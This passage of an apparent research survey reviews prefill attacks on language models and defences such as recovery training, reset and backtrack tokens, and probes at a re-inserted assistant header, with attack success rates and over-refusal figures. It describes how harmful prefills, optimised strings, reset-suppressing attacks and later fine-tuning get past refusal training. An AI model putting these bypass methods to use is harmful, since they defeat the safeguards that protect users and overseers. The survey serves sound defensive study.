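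The researchers ran the experiment in both directions. First, they let Llama answer the open prompt freely and swapped in the entries for the prompt that named a topic. In all eight pairs, Llama then wrongly called its own answer prefilled for at least one timing of the swap. Swapping from the first token onwards had this effect in five pairs. Second, for the five topics on which short prefills reliably triggered detection, they prefilled an answer to the open prompt and swapped in the entries for the prompt that matched the prefill. This lowered the probability of a "prefilled" verdict, which had been between 0.56 and 0.99, to below 0.01 for four topics and to 0.16 for the fifth.

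G. and Lindsey conclude that the model compares its answer with an intention stored at the user's tokens. A simpler explanation is possible, because swapping the entries at those tokens also changes what the user appears to have asked. If the question now seems to be about haggis, an answer about pizza looks wrong, and a model told to look for prefills may label it a prefill. The experiment shows that the verdict depends on a comparison between the prompt and the answer, but it doesn't establish that the model uses a stored intention.

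Another control tested whether surprise explained the verdict. Aligned models are more certain of the next token when they read their own text than when they read another model's, partly because of an internal signal of how unexpected each token was. The researchers split the effect of the swap into the part along the directions for surprise and uncertainty and the remainder. The first part alone left the verdict unchanged, while the remainder reproduced the full effect. So a model's predictions can react to text it didn't write through one mechanism while its explicit report depends on another, which seems to operate only when the model is about to give a verdict.

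*Sleight of Word Benchmark* (Cetoli, 2026) also found that models can react to inserted text without reporting it. The test replaced every "the" in a reply with an unrelated word while the model was still writing. All 19 open-weight models became less certain of the tokens that followed, and between 12% and 48% of replies, depending on the model, still gave the correct answer. Fewer than 0.1% of replies said that a word had been substituted. Models that remarked on the odd word tended to call it a typo, a joke or the user's mistake. Nobody asked the models about tampering, so some might have detected it if asked.

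A harmful prefill doesn't change how the model interprets the request, so the model probably still has the information it needs for a comparison like Llama's. But if a model makes that comparison only when asked who wrote the text, the comparison won't help while the model is continuing its reply.

### From preferences to harmful text

Wang and colleagues tested models on 331 questions about ethics and traits such as power-seeking and deception, which are closer to harmful content. When text was inserted in the reasoning, resistance rose from 48.7% to 86.8% for Opus 4.5 and from 30.1% to 66.3% for Gemini 3 Flash. Opus 4.5's accuracy at detecting insertions fell from 67.2% to 52.7%, where guessing would score 50%. Essentially none of the 493 replies that resisted treated the inserted text as someone else's. In one case, an inserted answer claimed that it was wrong to wake a niece for school.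 Opus 4.5 reversed this and said that its first response had been overthinking the question.

This supports the view that models can resist objectionable content without recognizing that it was inserted. But the 86.8% can't serve as an estimate of recovery from harmful prefills. A model can easily reverse an opinion on a moral question in the next sentence, while a harmful prefill may commit it to a detailed procedure in which each step strongly predicts the next.

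With harmful prefills, too, whether a model disowns the text seems to depend largely on safety training. Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, tested ten open-weight models, asking after each reply whether the model had meant to say it or had said it by accident. Where the prefill had changed whether the model refused, the models claimed the reply as intended 25.3% of the time on average. When the models disowned a reply, they mostly cited safety or refusal.

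In six of the models, removing the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues had identified almost eliminated the difference between how often the models claimed ordinary replies and prefilled ones as their own. Removing a random direction also reduced the difference in most cases, so the effect isn't entirely specific to refusal. When asked instead whether anyone had tampered with their reply, three Qwen3 models almost always said no, with or without a prefill. Yet one of them, Qwen3-14B, had disowned about 87% of its prefilled replies when the question was about intention, so it could reject a reply without recognising that someone else had started it.

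Nguyen and colleagues also trained nine models to answer the intention question correctly. Prefill attacks then succeeded more often on most of the models, whereas they should have succeeded less often if better recognition led to recovery. The training rewarded a correct answer after the reply was over, which may do nothing to make a model stop during the reply. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a model's account of its own output as a safety measure.

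As with the preference results, a model therefore doesn't have to detect an insertion to turn away from harmful prefilled text, and training models to reject harmful content needn't first teach them to recognise their own writing. The rates from the preference results don't apply to harmful prefills, however, and neither study shows whether models that detect prefills well also recover from harmful ones more often.

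Few suitable models are left for that test. According to *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, like the newest Claude models, don't support partial prefills. The open-weight models that Wang and colleagues tested hardly detected insertions. Opus 4.5 detects insertions and accepts prefills, but it will be available only until Anthropic retires it.

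## Supervised training on examples of recovery

Ordinary safety data contains almost no replies that begin harmfully and then turn back to refusal, so researchers have written some and trained models on them. Qi and colleagues did this for Llama-2-7B-Chat with only 256 harmful requests. Later groups extended the method to every position in a harmful answer, to harmful text in the middle of a refusal, and to larger models. The training works very well on harmful prefills that resemble the training examples but less well on longer ones, and some versions make the model refuse many harmless requests.

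### What a recovery example contains

Qi and colleagues built their safety data from triplets of a harmful request x, a harmful answer h and a refusal r. Most of the requests came from an earlier collection of prompts that people had written to provoke a model, and none appeared in the test benchmarks. The original Llama-2-7B-Chat generated the refusals, and a copy fine-tuned until it stopped refusing generated the harmful answers.

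Each time a triplet comes up in training, the software draws a number k. Half the time k is 0, and the example is a request followed by a refusal. Otherwise k is a random whole number from 1 to 100, and the example contains the request, the first k tokens of the harmful answer, and then the refusal. For a request about getting into a neighbour's flat, the response might begin with an agreement to help and the start of a list, cut off in mid-sentence and followed directly by "I cannot fulfill your request".

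Training minimises a weighted sum of two losses:

α × average of [ −log P(r | x, h(1), …, h(k)) ] + (1 − α) × average of [ −log P(y | z) ]

The part weighted by α teaches refusal. The other part trains the model to keep answering harmless requests as it did before. It uses harmless requests z from Alpaca, a public set of instructions, with answers y that the original model wrote. Qi and colleagues set α to 0.2 and used 16 safety examples and 64 harmless ones in each update. On average, only about 8 of these 80 examples contain harmful text. Ten passes over the triplets take 160 updates.

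The harmful tokens appear in the formula only after the bar, as part of the context. They affect the prediction of the refusal, but training does not reward the model for predicting them.

| Part of the training text | Does the model read it? | Does predicting it lower the loss? |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | Yes | No |
| First k tokens of the harmful answer | Yes | No |
| Refusal | Yes | Yes |
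| Harmless request | Yes | No |
| The original model's answer to the harmless request | Yes | Yes |

If the loss also covered the harmful tokens, the same examples would teach the model to start a harmful answer and then apologise for it.

Qi and colleagues concede that this training text isn't coherent language and that neither human writers nor the model itself would be likely to produce it. They regard this as the reason to add it artificially. The risk of teaching the model to write disjointed text seems small, since training rewards an abrupt break only after harmful text in the model's own turn, and such text rarely occurs when a model refuses from the first word. The break also provides most of the training signal. In the middle of a harmful sentence, the model gives the first word of a refusal a very low probability, so the gradient there is close to its maximum. A smoother turn,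 in which the model first explains why it is stopping, would be more useful to a reader, but its first few words would still have to interrupt the harmful text.

### Results on Llama-2

The attack success rate fell from 42.1% to 2.8% with 5 tokens of a harmful answer prefilled, and from 57.0% to 4.5% with 40 tokens. GPT-4 scored the replies for harmfulness on a five-point scale, and only the top score counted as a successful attack, so partly helpful answers could pass as safe. The harmful answers in this test came from a jailbroken GPT-3.5-Turbo, whereas those used in training came from Llama, so the model had learned more than to reject the style of its training examples.

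The improvement evidently comes from practice at refusing after harmful text, not from more safety training of the usual kind. When Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on the same 256 requests and refusals without the harmful openings, prefills of 25 tokens still succeeded on 75.3% of requests, compared with 3.8% when the openings were included.

Qi and colleagues also tried two attacks that let the model write the start of its reply. In one, they searched for a string of characters to append to the request, optimising it against the model under test. The success rate, averaged over the three most successful of ten searches, fell after training from 36.5% to 18.4% on HEx-PHI and from 65.6% to 19.0% on AdvBench. In the other, they sampled a reply under each of many randomness settings and kept the most harmful. Success fell from 54.9% to 11.3% on HEx-PHI and from 84.3% to 1.0% on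 the MaliciousInstruct benchmark. Both attacks target only the opening of the reply, so a model that can still refuse a few words later should resist them better. The optimised strings still sometimes worked, which suggests that an attacker who can adapt to the trained model can still succeed some of the time.

The prefill results, by contrast, are for single attempts, so an attacker who can retry at no cost would still succeed on more requests.

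The training made the model only slightly less useful in general. Its win rate on AlpacaEval, where a judge compares a model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model, fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. AlpacaEval consists of ordinary requests, so it is a poor test of how often the model refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous.

### A turn to refusal at every position

A recovery example shows the model how to switch from harm to refusal at only one point in an answer. Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe*, argued that this is too little practice. They had found that Llama-3-8B-Instruct almost never refused if it didn't do so at once. Across 800 attack prompts, refusal words appeared within the first five tokens of 478 replies and later than that in only two.

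Their method, Decoupled Refusal Training, adds a second term to the safety loss:

−log P(r | x, h(1), …, h(k)) − Σ log P("sorry" | x, h(1), …, h(t−1))

The term on the left is essentially the recovery loss of Qi and colleagues, with the harmful answer cut at any point from its start to its end. The sum runs over every position t in the harmful answer, and at each one training raises the probability that the next word is "sorry", whatever the harmful answer says there. A harmful answer of 200 tokens therefore provides 200 places to train the turn to refusal instead of one. The network produces a prediction at every position whenever it processes a text, so the additional training takes little computation. As before, the loss does not reward the model for predicting the harmful tokens.

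Yuan and colleagues trained base models on 60,000 helpful examples and 3,000 harmful requests. They tested the models with six attacks, each on up to 200 requests, and had people judge one reply per request. None of the six is a standard prefill. The closest removes the chat template's markers, so the request looks like ordinary text for the model to complete. In another, the request emerges only gradually during a code-completion task, so the model's own output becomes harmful partway through. The table shows the attack success rates for Llama-3-70B.

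| Safety training | Average of six attacks | Text completion | Code completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain refusals | 70.6% | 95.0% | 86.0% |
| With harmful openings | 47.3% | 25.0% | 88.0% |
| With "sorry" at every position | 14.6% | 5.0% | 28.0% |
| With both | 8.8% | 4.0% | 21.5% |

Training with harmful openings alone helped greatly against text completion, where the model has to stop a harmful text early, but not at all against code completion. Training at every position accounts for most of the improvement on both. Including harmful answers in the training data isn't enough, because DPO on the same safety data did nothing against the code attack. This fits the earlier argument that DPO can separate a refusal from a harmful answer by changing only the probabilities of their first few tokens.

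The average attack success rate for Mistral's 8×7B model fell by about as much, from 79.1% to 8.7%. For both base models, average scores on mathematics, knowledge and general helpfulness hardly changed. When the researchers applied the method to the finished Llama-3-70B-Instruct, the average attack success rate fell from 34.9% to 2.2%, and the average of the three helpfulness scores fell from 89.3 to 87.0.

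The trained models also refused later in their replies. After ordinary safety training, about 20% of refusal words in safe replies came after the start, compared with 50% to 55% after the new training. With the "sorry" term, 22.3% of replies contained a refusal after the thirtieth token. To check how much harm came before these late refusals, Yuan and colleagues recounted the results, counting a reply as safe only if it contained no harmful steps or information. Attack success rates rose very little, so the model nearly always stopped before giving away anything useful.

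### One fixed word as an exit

Training one word to appear after any harmful text could teach a model a narrow habit instead of a general ability to recover. The model might learn only that "sorry" follows certain English phrases, or that a reply containing "sorry" needs no further refusal. Yuan and colleagues tested the second possibility by prefilling replies with text that apologised and then offered to answer anyway. The model stayed safe on every request they tried. It also stayed safe when they gave it harmful requests in English, French, Spanish, German and Chinese, even though the training data was entirely in English.

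Both results count against the simplest version of the objection. But the multilingual requests had no prefill, and a single apologetic opening is a narrow test. The researchers say adaptive attacks remain possible. Recovery that always relies on the same word would also be fragile on an open-weight model, because the user controls how the software picks each token and could block that word.

### Over-refusal and how to reduce it

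The clearest drawback of Decoupled Refusal Training appeared on XSTest, whose harmless requests include questions about "killing" a computer program. Llama-3-70B wrongly refused 18.8% of these requests after ordinary safety training and 64.0% after the new method. The training data probably explains much of this increase, because its harmful answers were full of alarming words and its helpful examples presumably contained few. The model could therefore do well in training by refusing whenever such words appeared.

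Yuan and colleagues then added 200 borderline examples to the training data. Over-refusal fell to 18.0%, about its starting level, while the average attack success rate rose from 8.8% to 13.2%. They describe this as a minor loss of safety, although it is a 50% increase in successful attacks. The researchers took the added examples from XSTest and tested on the rest of that set, so the improvement may be smaller on borderline requests written by other people. Still, 200 examples among more than 60,000 undid most of the increase in over-refusal on this benchmark, so over-refusal seems to come largely from what the training set leaves out.

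The harmless anchor in the original recipe has the same gap, since Alpaca consists of everyday instructions. To prevent excessive refusal, the anchor would also need full answers to requests that sound alarming but are harmless. It might also need harmless answers that contain alarming text partway through, because a recovery-trained model has to decide in mid-response whether to stop.

### Training on the worst of several harmful states

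Lyu and colleagues showed that a few harmful tokens in the middle of a refusal could make a model abandon it, and that training on harmful openings only partly prevented this. They therefore trained on refusals interrupted in this way, using an idea from adversarial training, in which a program searches for the inputs a model handles worst and trains the model on them.

For each triplet, the software takes the first 50 tokens of the harmful answer. It picks 32 random points in the refusal, cuts the refusal at each and attaches the harmful span. This gives 32 partial responses that begin by declining and then turn harmful. It scores each one by

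Φ = H − R

where H is the average log-probability per token that the model gives to the next part of the harmful answer. R is the same average for a refusal opening, taken over whichever of four standard openings the model finds most likely. A high Φ means that the model leans strongly towards continuing the harm.

Suppose that after one partial response the model gives the harmful continuation a typical probability of 0.5 per token and the best refusal opening 0.05. In natural logarithms, Φ is about −0.7 + 3.0 = 2.3. After a second partial response, the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.3, and Φ is about −0.4. Training uses the first partial response, where Φ is higher, and teaches the model to write the full refusal from there. The hardest case changes as the model improves, so the software repeats the search at every update.

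With the adversarial version, attacks succeeded much less often when the harmful text was inside a refusal, which is the problem the method was designed for. With 25-token harmful spans, the attack success rate for Llama-2-7B-Chat was 2.7%, compared with 18.4% after training on harmful openings alone. With 100-token spans, the rates were 5.9% and 34.3%. The adversarial version had no consistent advantage when the harmful text was at the start of the reply. The table gives the success rates for these ordinary prefills at four depths.

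| Model | Training | 25 tokens | 50 tokens | 75 tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Harmful openings | 3.8% | 9.0% | 13.2% | 20.9% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Worst of 32 insertions | 6.5% | 11.0% | 13.5% | 21.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Harmful openings | 1.3% | 4.2% | 20.6% | 29.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Worst of 32 insertions | 1.6% | 4.2% | 10.9% | 23.1% |
| Gemma-2-9b-it | Harmful openings | 7.1% | 13.5% | 22.0% | 22.6% |
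| Gemma-2-9b-it | Worst of 32 insertions | 13.8% | 18.1% | 27.1% | 29.2% |

For Gemma, the adversarial version was worse at every depth. Even so, training on varied positions carried over to the start of the reply better than training at the start carried over to the middle. For Llama-2 at 25 tokens, switching to the adversarial version raised the success rate of prefills by less than 3 points and lowered the success rate of insertions by almost 16 points. Developers who expect both kinds of harmful text would probably do best to train on both.

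It isn't clear how much the search for the worst case contributes. The experiments compare it with training on harmful openings, but not with training on randomly chosen insertions, so the variety of positions might account for the whole improvement. The scoring may also overstate the trained models' improvement. An attack counted as failed if a standard refusal phrase appeared anywhere in the next 50 tokens, even if the model then went back to the harmful answer, and training had taught the models to produce such phrases. The published results cover only attack success. Over-refusal was also worth measuring, because half the examples in each update were safety examples, compared with a fifth in the training by Qi and colleagues.

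### Matching the reply the model would have given

The developer of a recovery example has to supply a refusal. Consistency training instead teaches the model to behave the same way with and without some manipulation, so that its own normal behaviour serves as the target. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, tested four versions against prefills:

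- Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) trains the model to give the manipulated prompt the reply it gave to the clean one.
- Activation consistency training matches the hidden states that pass from layer to layer.
- MLP consistency training matches the states inside the MLPs.
- Attention consistency training matches how each attention head distributes its weight over earlier tokens.

For a harmful prefill, the clean reply is usually the refusal the model would have written without the prefill. BCT then amounts to training on recovery examples in which the model writes its own refusals, much as Llama-2 did for Qi and colleagues.

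Only BCT worked. Gautam and colleagues report that the other three methods had degenerate losses, which contributed almost nothing to training. This seems to be because those methods compare internal states at the tokens that both versions of a prompt share. With a prefill, the shared tokens are those of the request, and in a transformer the prefill doesn't change the states of tokens that come before it. The states therefore already match, and there is nothing to correct. The three methods can work when the manipulation is wrapped around the request, because the wrapper changes how the model processes it.

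The researchers subtracted the compliance rate without a prefill from the rate with one. After BCT, this difference was 0.0% on 50 prefill attacks, averaged over Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-3-27B-IT. However, a model that complied with 10% of requests in both conditions would also score zero. The training and test prefills came from the same 23-part scheme, devised by Struppek and colleagues, so the result provides the strongest evidence for the kinds of opening used in training. The judge had to label each reply as either refusal or compliance, with no separate category for hollow compliance or for replies that turned to refusal partway through.

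Training against other problems also helped a little. A prefill raised the untrained Gemma model's compliance rate by 52 percentage points. The increase was 34 points after BCT on ordinary jailbreaks and also after MLP consistency training on sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. It was 40 points after BCT on conversations in which users repeatedly rejected the model's answers, but that training also raised the success rate on the jailbreak test from 49% to 87%. If the model was complying more often without a prefill, a prefill had less room to raise the rate, and the apparent improvement may reflect weaker refusal.

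### Prefills longer than those in training

The adversarial experiments also show that models recover less often as the prefill gets longer. Lyu and colleagues always cut the harmful answer at 50 tokens in training, yet every model did better at 25 tokens than at 50. A short prefill therefore matters more for recovery than one that matches the trained length. Attack success rates rose further beyond 50 tokens, most sharply for Llama-3.1 trained on harmful openings, from 4.2% at 50 tokens to 20.6% at 75. That jump suggests that the model's ability to recover was partly limited to the trained range.

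Varying where the harmful text is cut off in the training examples may help. Qi and colleagues cut it at a random point between 1 and 100 tokens, and the success rate of prefill attacks on their model rose only from 2.8% to 4.5% as the prefill grew from 5 to 40 tokens. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two groups judged replies differently and tested different prefill lengths.

Zhang and colleagues ran the hardest test of how far into a harmful answer a model can recover. With a 500-token prefill, a version of Gemma-2-9B with deep alignment training refused 47% to 61% of the time, compared with about 0% to 1% for the untreated model. In the training recipe of Qi and colleagues, the harmful text runs for at most 100 tokens before the refusal begins. If the Gemma model followed that recipe, it recovered at five times the greatest depth in its training examples. A rule such as "refuse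 near the start" could not produce that result, so the model must have learned something that applies to harmful text more generally.

The model still continued the harmful text in roughly half of cases. Training on longer harmful openings might lower that rate. Decoupled Refusal Training already covers whole harmful answers, but its tests did not use prefills of hundreds of tokens.

A model can also gain some resistance without training on harmful prefills, which matters because attackers can choose openings that no training set contains. *Fail-Closed Alignment* cut the average success rate of prefill attacks from 49.6% to 21.7% this way. That is still well above the 2.8% to 4.5% that Qi and colleagues achieved on short prefills, although the models and tests differ. Training directly on harmful prefills seems to protect better against the kinds it covers, and developers could presumably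 combine it with more general training.

### Recovery examples in the prompt

Developers can also put recovery examples in the prompt instead of the training data. The prompt then contains a few exchanges in which a reply begins harmfully and turns to refusal, and the model may imitate this pattern in its next reply. This needs no fine-tuning, so a developer can try it in minutes on a hosted model.

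Putting examples of recovery in the prompt is a much weaker safeguard on an open-weight model, because anyone who can write the start of the reply can also delete the examples. Over-refusal is also harder to avoid than in training, where Qi and colleagues balanced every safety example with four harmless ones. A prompt has room for only a few examples, and if they all end in refusal, the simplest pattern for the model to imitate is to refuse whatever comes next. Adding exchanges in which the model fully answers a harmless request should help, but it makes every prompt longer and weakens the demonstration of recovery.

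### What later fine-tuning removes

Recovery training changes the model's parameters, so editing a prompt can't remove its effect, but further training can still undo it. Qi and colleagues took Llama-2-7B-Chat with and without their recovery training and fine-tuned both versions on several kinds of data. They repeated each run with a warm-up, which gradually increases the size of the updates over the first ten steps. The table shows the share of HEx-PHI requests that received harmful answers after this fine-tuning.

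| Later fine-tuning data | Original model | Recovery-trained model | Original model, with warm-up | Recovery-trained model, with warm-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful answers | 88.9% | 55.2% | 89.4% | 51.5% |
| Examples of absolute obedience | 79.5% | 53.9% | 44.8% | 37.0% |
| Summaries of conversations | 23.4% | 2.1% | 3.8% | 0.6% |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.8% | 3.3% | 1.5% |
| School mathematics | 3.3% | 0.9% | 2.9% | 0.9% |

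After fine-tuning on a hundred harmful examples, the recovery-trained model answered more than half of the harmful requests, compared with 88.9% for the original model. That is a real improvement, but it would hardly deter someone who can fine-tune the model, as any user of an open-weight model can. When the later data was harmless, the recovery-trained model lost much less of its safety than the original did, but a warm-up removes much of that advantage. With a warm-up and no recovery examples, the original model answered 3.8% of harmful requests after training on the summarising task, down from 23.4%.

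These tests had no prefill, so they measure whether the model still refuses when it writes the whole reply. Recovery could fade faster than this kind of refusal, particularly if the later training data contains no examples of it. A company that fine-tunes a recovery-trained model would have to repeat the prefill tests to find out whether the model still recovers.

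## Reset tokens and safety checks during generation

A model trained on recovery examples can only add a refusal after the harmful text, which stays in the reply. Other methods also use the software that runs the model. In some, the model learns to emit a special token that makes the software delete text. In others, the software checks the response at intervals and stops generation if the response has become harmful. Both approaches do well in tests, but they depend on software that the user of an open-weight model controls.

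### A token that discards the reply

*Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* (Zhang, Chi and colleagues, 2024) introduced a reset token. (This is not the Zhang group that tested prefills of up to 2,500 tokens.) If a reply has turned harmful, the model can emit this token and start over with a safe answer. The failed text stays in the model's context, which may help it avoid the same mistake. When the reply ends, the software deletes everything up to and including the reset token and sends the user the rest.

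The researchers trained the base versions of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B in two stages. The first was supervised fine-tuning on a request x, a harmful answer h and a safe answer s. A classifier, Meta's Llama Guard 2, tested random openings of h until it found one that was already harmful. If that opening has k tokens, training minimises

−log P(reset, s | x, h(1), …, h(k)) − log P(s | x)

As with recovery examples, the harmful tokens are only context. This stage had little effect by itself. On harmful requests, Llama reset in 0.2% of its replies and Gemma in 2.4%.

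The second stage was DPO, with two kinds of preference pair:

| Better answer | Worse answer |
|---|---|
| Harmful opening, reset, safe answer | The whole harmful answer |
| The whole safe answer | Opening of the safe answer, reset, harmful answer |

In the first kind of pair, both answers begin with the same harmful opening, so its contributions to the two scores cancel and training does not make it more likely. The answers first differ at the reset token, so the DPO shortcut that contributes to shallow alignment acts here at the point where the model has to turn back. That may be why this stage worked so much better. After this stage, Llama reset in 49.9% of its replies to harmful requests and Gemma in 60.6%.

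The table compares these models with models trained on the same data without resets. It gives the share of requests that ended in a harmful answer, counting one final reply per request.

| Test | Llama, no resets | Llama, resets | Gemma, no resets | Gemma, resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 5.2% | 1.5% | 10.8% | 6.1% |
| Direct request, more random sampling | 14.4% | 2.8% | 25.2% | 7.6% |
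| Harmful prefill | 85.0% | 2.6% | 50.4% | 11.6% |
| Optimised string (GCG) | 62.5% | 16.5% | 77.0% | 32.0% |
| Optimised string that also suppresses resets | 73.0% | 21.0% | 82.0% | 27.5% |
| Long jailbreak prompt (AutoDAN) | 84.0% | 37.0% | 82.0% | 60.0% |

The improvement was largest for harmful prefills, after which Llama reset 98.9% of the time. These prefills contained only an agreement to help, so the result doesn't show whether the model would reset deep into a detailed answer. Llama Guard 2 both chose the training openings and labeled the replies to direct requests, so the models may have learned to reset on text that this classifier flags.

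The attack that also suppresses resets used about four times the usual amount of computation, yet it did only slightly better than the ordinary search on Llama and slightly worse on Gemma. The attacker's string has to keep the reset token improbable at every position of a long answer, which is harder than influencing the first few words. Even without an attack, Llama with resets gave at least one harmful answer to 16% of requests when each was sampled ten times, down from 66% without resets.

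### False resets and delay

Llama reset in half of its replies to direct harmful requests. The comparison model answered only 5.2% of these requests harmfully, so most of the resets were probably unnecessary. In one published example, the model declined to write a tutorial on fake news, reset, and declined again. Zhang, Chi and colleagues considered penalising needless resets directly, using preference pairs in which the answers before and after the reset were both safe, but they didn't try it.

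On these requests, the first token that the user would keep arrived about a second later on average, and the models produced about 12% fewer useful tokens per second. Lowering the reset token's logit by 5 removed most of this slowdown and left safety about the same. Lowering it by 20 doubled the rate of harmful answers. On ordinary requests the models almost never reset. Scores on MT-Bench, a test of general helpfulness, rose from 6.68 to 7.12 for Llama and fell from 5.20 to 4.96 for Gemma.

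### Deleting only the faulty passage

If a long, useful answer contains one bad sentence, starting again discards the useful text too. *BSAFE* (Sel, Li and colleagues, 2025) therefore trained models to replace only the faulty passage. The model emits a backtrack token, copies the passage to identify it, emits a second token, and writes a replacement before continuing. Each safety policy can have its own pair of tokens, so a developer could make corrections for bias more likely, or turn off the rule against medical information when the user is a medical researcher.

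The researchers tested this on 100 responses that began helpfully and then turned toxic. With one reply each, the attack success rate for Gemma 2 9B was 52% for the ordinary chat model, 45% with resetting and 9% with BSAFE. The test responses follow the same pattern as BSAFE's training data, which favours BSAFE. It is also unclear what the 45% measures, because Sel and colleagues attribute the resetting method they tested to Qi and colleagues, whose recovery examples contain no reset token.

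BSAFE left scores on two mathematics benchmarks almost unchanged, but much of the same team later found that it made answers to general questions much worse. A stronger model preferred the BSAFE-trained model's answer only 28.2% of the time, against 71.8% for the ordinary chat model. The team attributed this to the training answers, which another model had written and which tended to be generic.

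*Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (RLBF; Sel, Keshava and colleagues, 2026) changed both the command and the training. The model emits one token for the type of violation and one for the number of tokens to delete, so removing a 40-token passage takes two tokens instead of a copy of the passage. When the models corrected themselves, they used about 73 fewer tokens per response than with BSAFE, which saves roughly 2.5 to 3.5 seconds on a hosted model. The software deletes the passage from what the user sees, but it stays in the model's context, as with a reset.

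For the supervised stage, they took good answers from the model being trained and inserted harmful passages into them. The original answer then shows both how much to delete and how to continue. A model trained this way won 49.4% of comparisons with the ordinary chat model, so the loss of quality had practically disappeared. In the reinforcement learning stage, the model wrote its own replies and a second model, the critic, judged them:

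| What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Writes a safe answer without backtracking | +1 |
| Writes harmful text and doesn't backtrack | −1 |
| Deletes harmful text and continues well | +1 |
| Deletes harmful text but continues badly or unsafely | −0.2 |
| Deletes harmless text | −0.5 |

These rewards meet the condition for teaching recovery that Young's result implied, because the model can still raise its reward from −1 to +1 by turning back. They also penalise needless deletions, which the earlier reset training did only indirectly. But a corrected answer earns as much as one that was never harmful, so apart from the risk of a bad correction, they give the model little incentive to avoid harmful text from the start.

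When harmful text was inserted in mid-response, the attack succeeded on 68% to 81% of requests to ordinary chat models of five sizes. The rate was 3% to 6% after the supervised stage and 3% to 7% after reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning added nothing in this test. It did help with harmful requests that came without inserted text, lowering the rate from 14% to 17% down to 1% to 2%, plausibly because it gives the model practice on its own mistakes. Scores on four general benchmarks changed by at most 0.3 points, but the tests don't include over-refusal.

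Sel and colleagues also report that the success rate of optimised strings on AdvBench fell from 65.6% to 4.7%, but the two figures may come from different models. All four baseline rates in this set of tests, which also covers changes to the sampling settings, match to the decimal those that Qi and colleagues published for Llama-2-7B-Chat. The RLBF experiments otherwise use Gemma 2 and Llama 3.

### Re-inserting the assistant header

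Any-Depth Alignment, the defence that Zhang, Estornell and colleagues proposed alongside their tests of long prefills, relies on the assistant header and does not change the model's weights. The header is the set of template tokens that open the assistant's turn, and safety training mostly teaches a model to refuse immediately after them. When these tokens are repeated in mid-response, the model is again at the point where it learned to refuse, now with the harmful text in context, and it often refuses.

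In the first version of the method, the software pauses at intervals, for example every 100 tokens. It appends the header to a temporary copy of the response and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens. If these contain a refusal, the software returns the refusal and ends the response. Otherwise, it discards the copy and continues the original response.

With the lookahead, Claude Sonnet 4 refused more than 95% of AdvBench requests with prefills of up to 500 tokens, whereas without it the refusal rate was already below 25% at 100 tokens. The rate with the lookahead was at least 90% across all four benchmarks and prefills of up to 2,500 tokens. The researchers couldn't insert Anthropic's actual header tokens, so they approximated them by adding another assistant message containing a single word. The lookahead works less well on models with weaker safety training, such as a small distilled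 version of DeepSeek-R1, because it can only bring out a refusal that the model would give at the start of a turn.

In the second version, the software appends the header and applies a linear probe to the model's hidden state at one of the header's tokens. The probe classifies the response as harmful or harmless without the model having to write anything. On validation data, it was more than 99.5% accurate and clearly better than a probe on the last token of the response itself. The header probe flagged nearly 100% of harmful prefills at every depth up to 2,500 tokens in all the open-weight models tested, including the DeepSeek model.

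The near-perfect rate may partly reflect the choice of data. The probe's harmful training texts and the test prefills came from the same jailbroken GPT model, so the probe could have learned some of that model's style. Style can't be the whole explanation, because the probe also worked when jailbreak prompts led the tested models to write the harmful text themselves.

### Comparison with self-reflection and external classifiers

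A simpler check is to ask the model whether its previous response was harmful. Another is to give the request and response to a separate classifier, such as Meta's Llama Guard or IBM's Granite Guardian. The table shows results for Gemma-2-9b-it. The middle column shows the average across four kinds of jailbreak prompt on 50 AdvBench requests, with a check every 25 tokens.

| Defence | Stopped after 500-token prefills (four benchmarks) | Success rate of jailbreak prompts | False alarms on XSTest |
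|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0–1.3% | 76.5% | 14.0% |
| Training on recovery examples | 47.0–61.3% | 62.5% | 12.8% |
| Self-reflection prompt | 95.0–99.2% | 0.5% | 20.6% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 91.0–94.9% | 9.0% | 1.3% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 | 95.6–99.6% | 0.5% | 8.6% |
| Header with lookahead | 79.2–93.6% | 19.5% | 6.2% |
| Header with probe | 99.7–100% | 2.0% | 0.4% |

The probe does best on prefills and raises the fewest false alarms. However, jailbreak prompts succeeded less often on average with Granite Guardian than with the probe on four of the five models tested. Self-reflection did very well on Gemma, but on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct it let 62.5% of attacks succeed, compared with 5.0% for the probe. It was also ineffective on reasoning models, which need to write at length before they give a useful verdict.

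The XSTest column shows how often the model itself refused a harmless request in the first two rows, and how often a check raised a false alarm in the others. Adding the probe doesn't reduce Gemma's own 14% over-refusal rate. Repeated checks also make a false alarm more likely. If each check had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, a 3,000-token reply with a check every 25 tokens would have about an 11% chance of at least one. In practice, the errors on one reply are probably correlated, which would lower that figure.

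The probe adds little computation because it reuses the model's earlier computation. Each check takes about as long as generating one extra token, around 25 milliseconds, so checking every 25 tokens adds about 4% to generation time. A lookahead of 20 tokens every 100 tokens can add up to 20%. The external classifiers reread the whole response at each check, which took almost 500 milliseconds for a 10,000-token response.

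Newer external classifiers have weakened this argument against them. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) describes one that scores each token as it arrives and takes 0.37 milliseconds per token when it monitors 64 responses at once. *PGuard* (2026) combines the two approaches. It builds a classifier into the software that runs the model, scores the model's hidden states during generation, and can send only flagged content to a slower external model to check.

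### Checks after further fine-tuning

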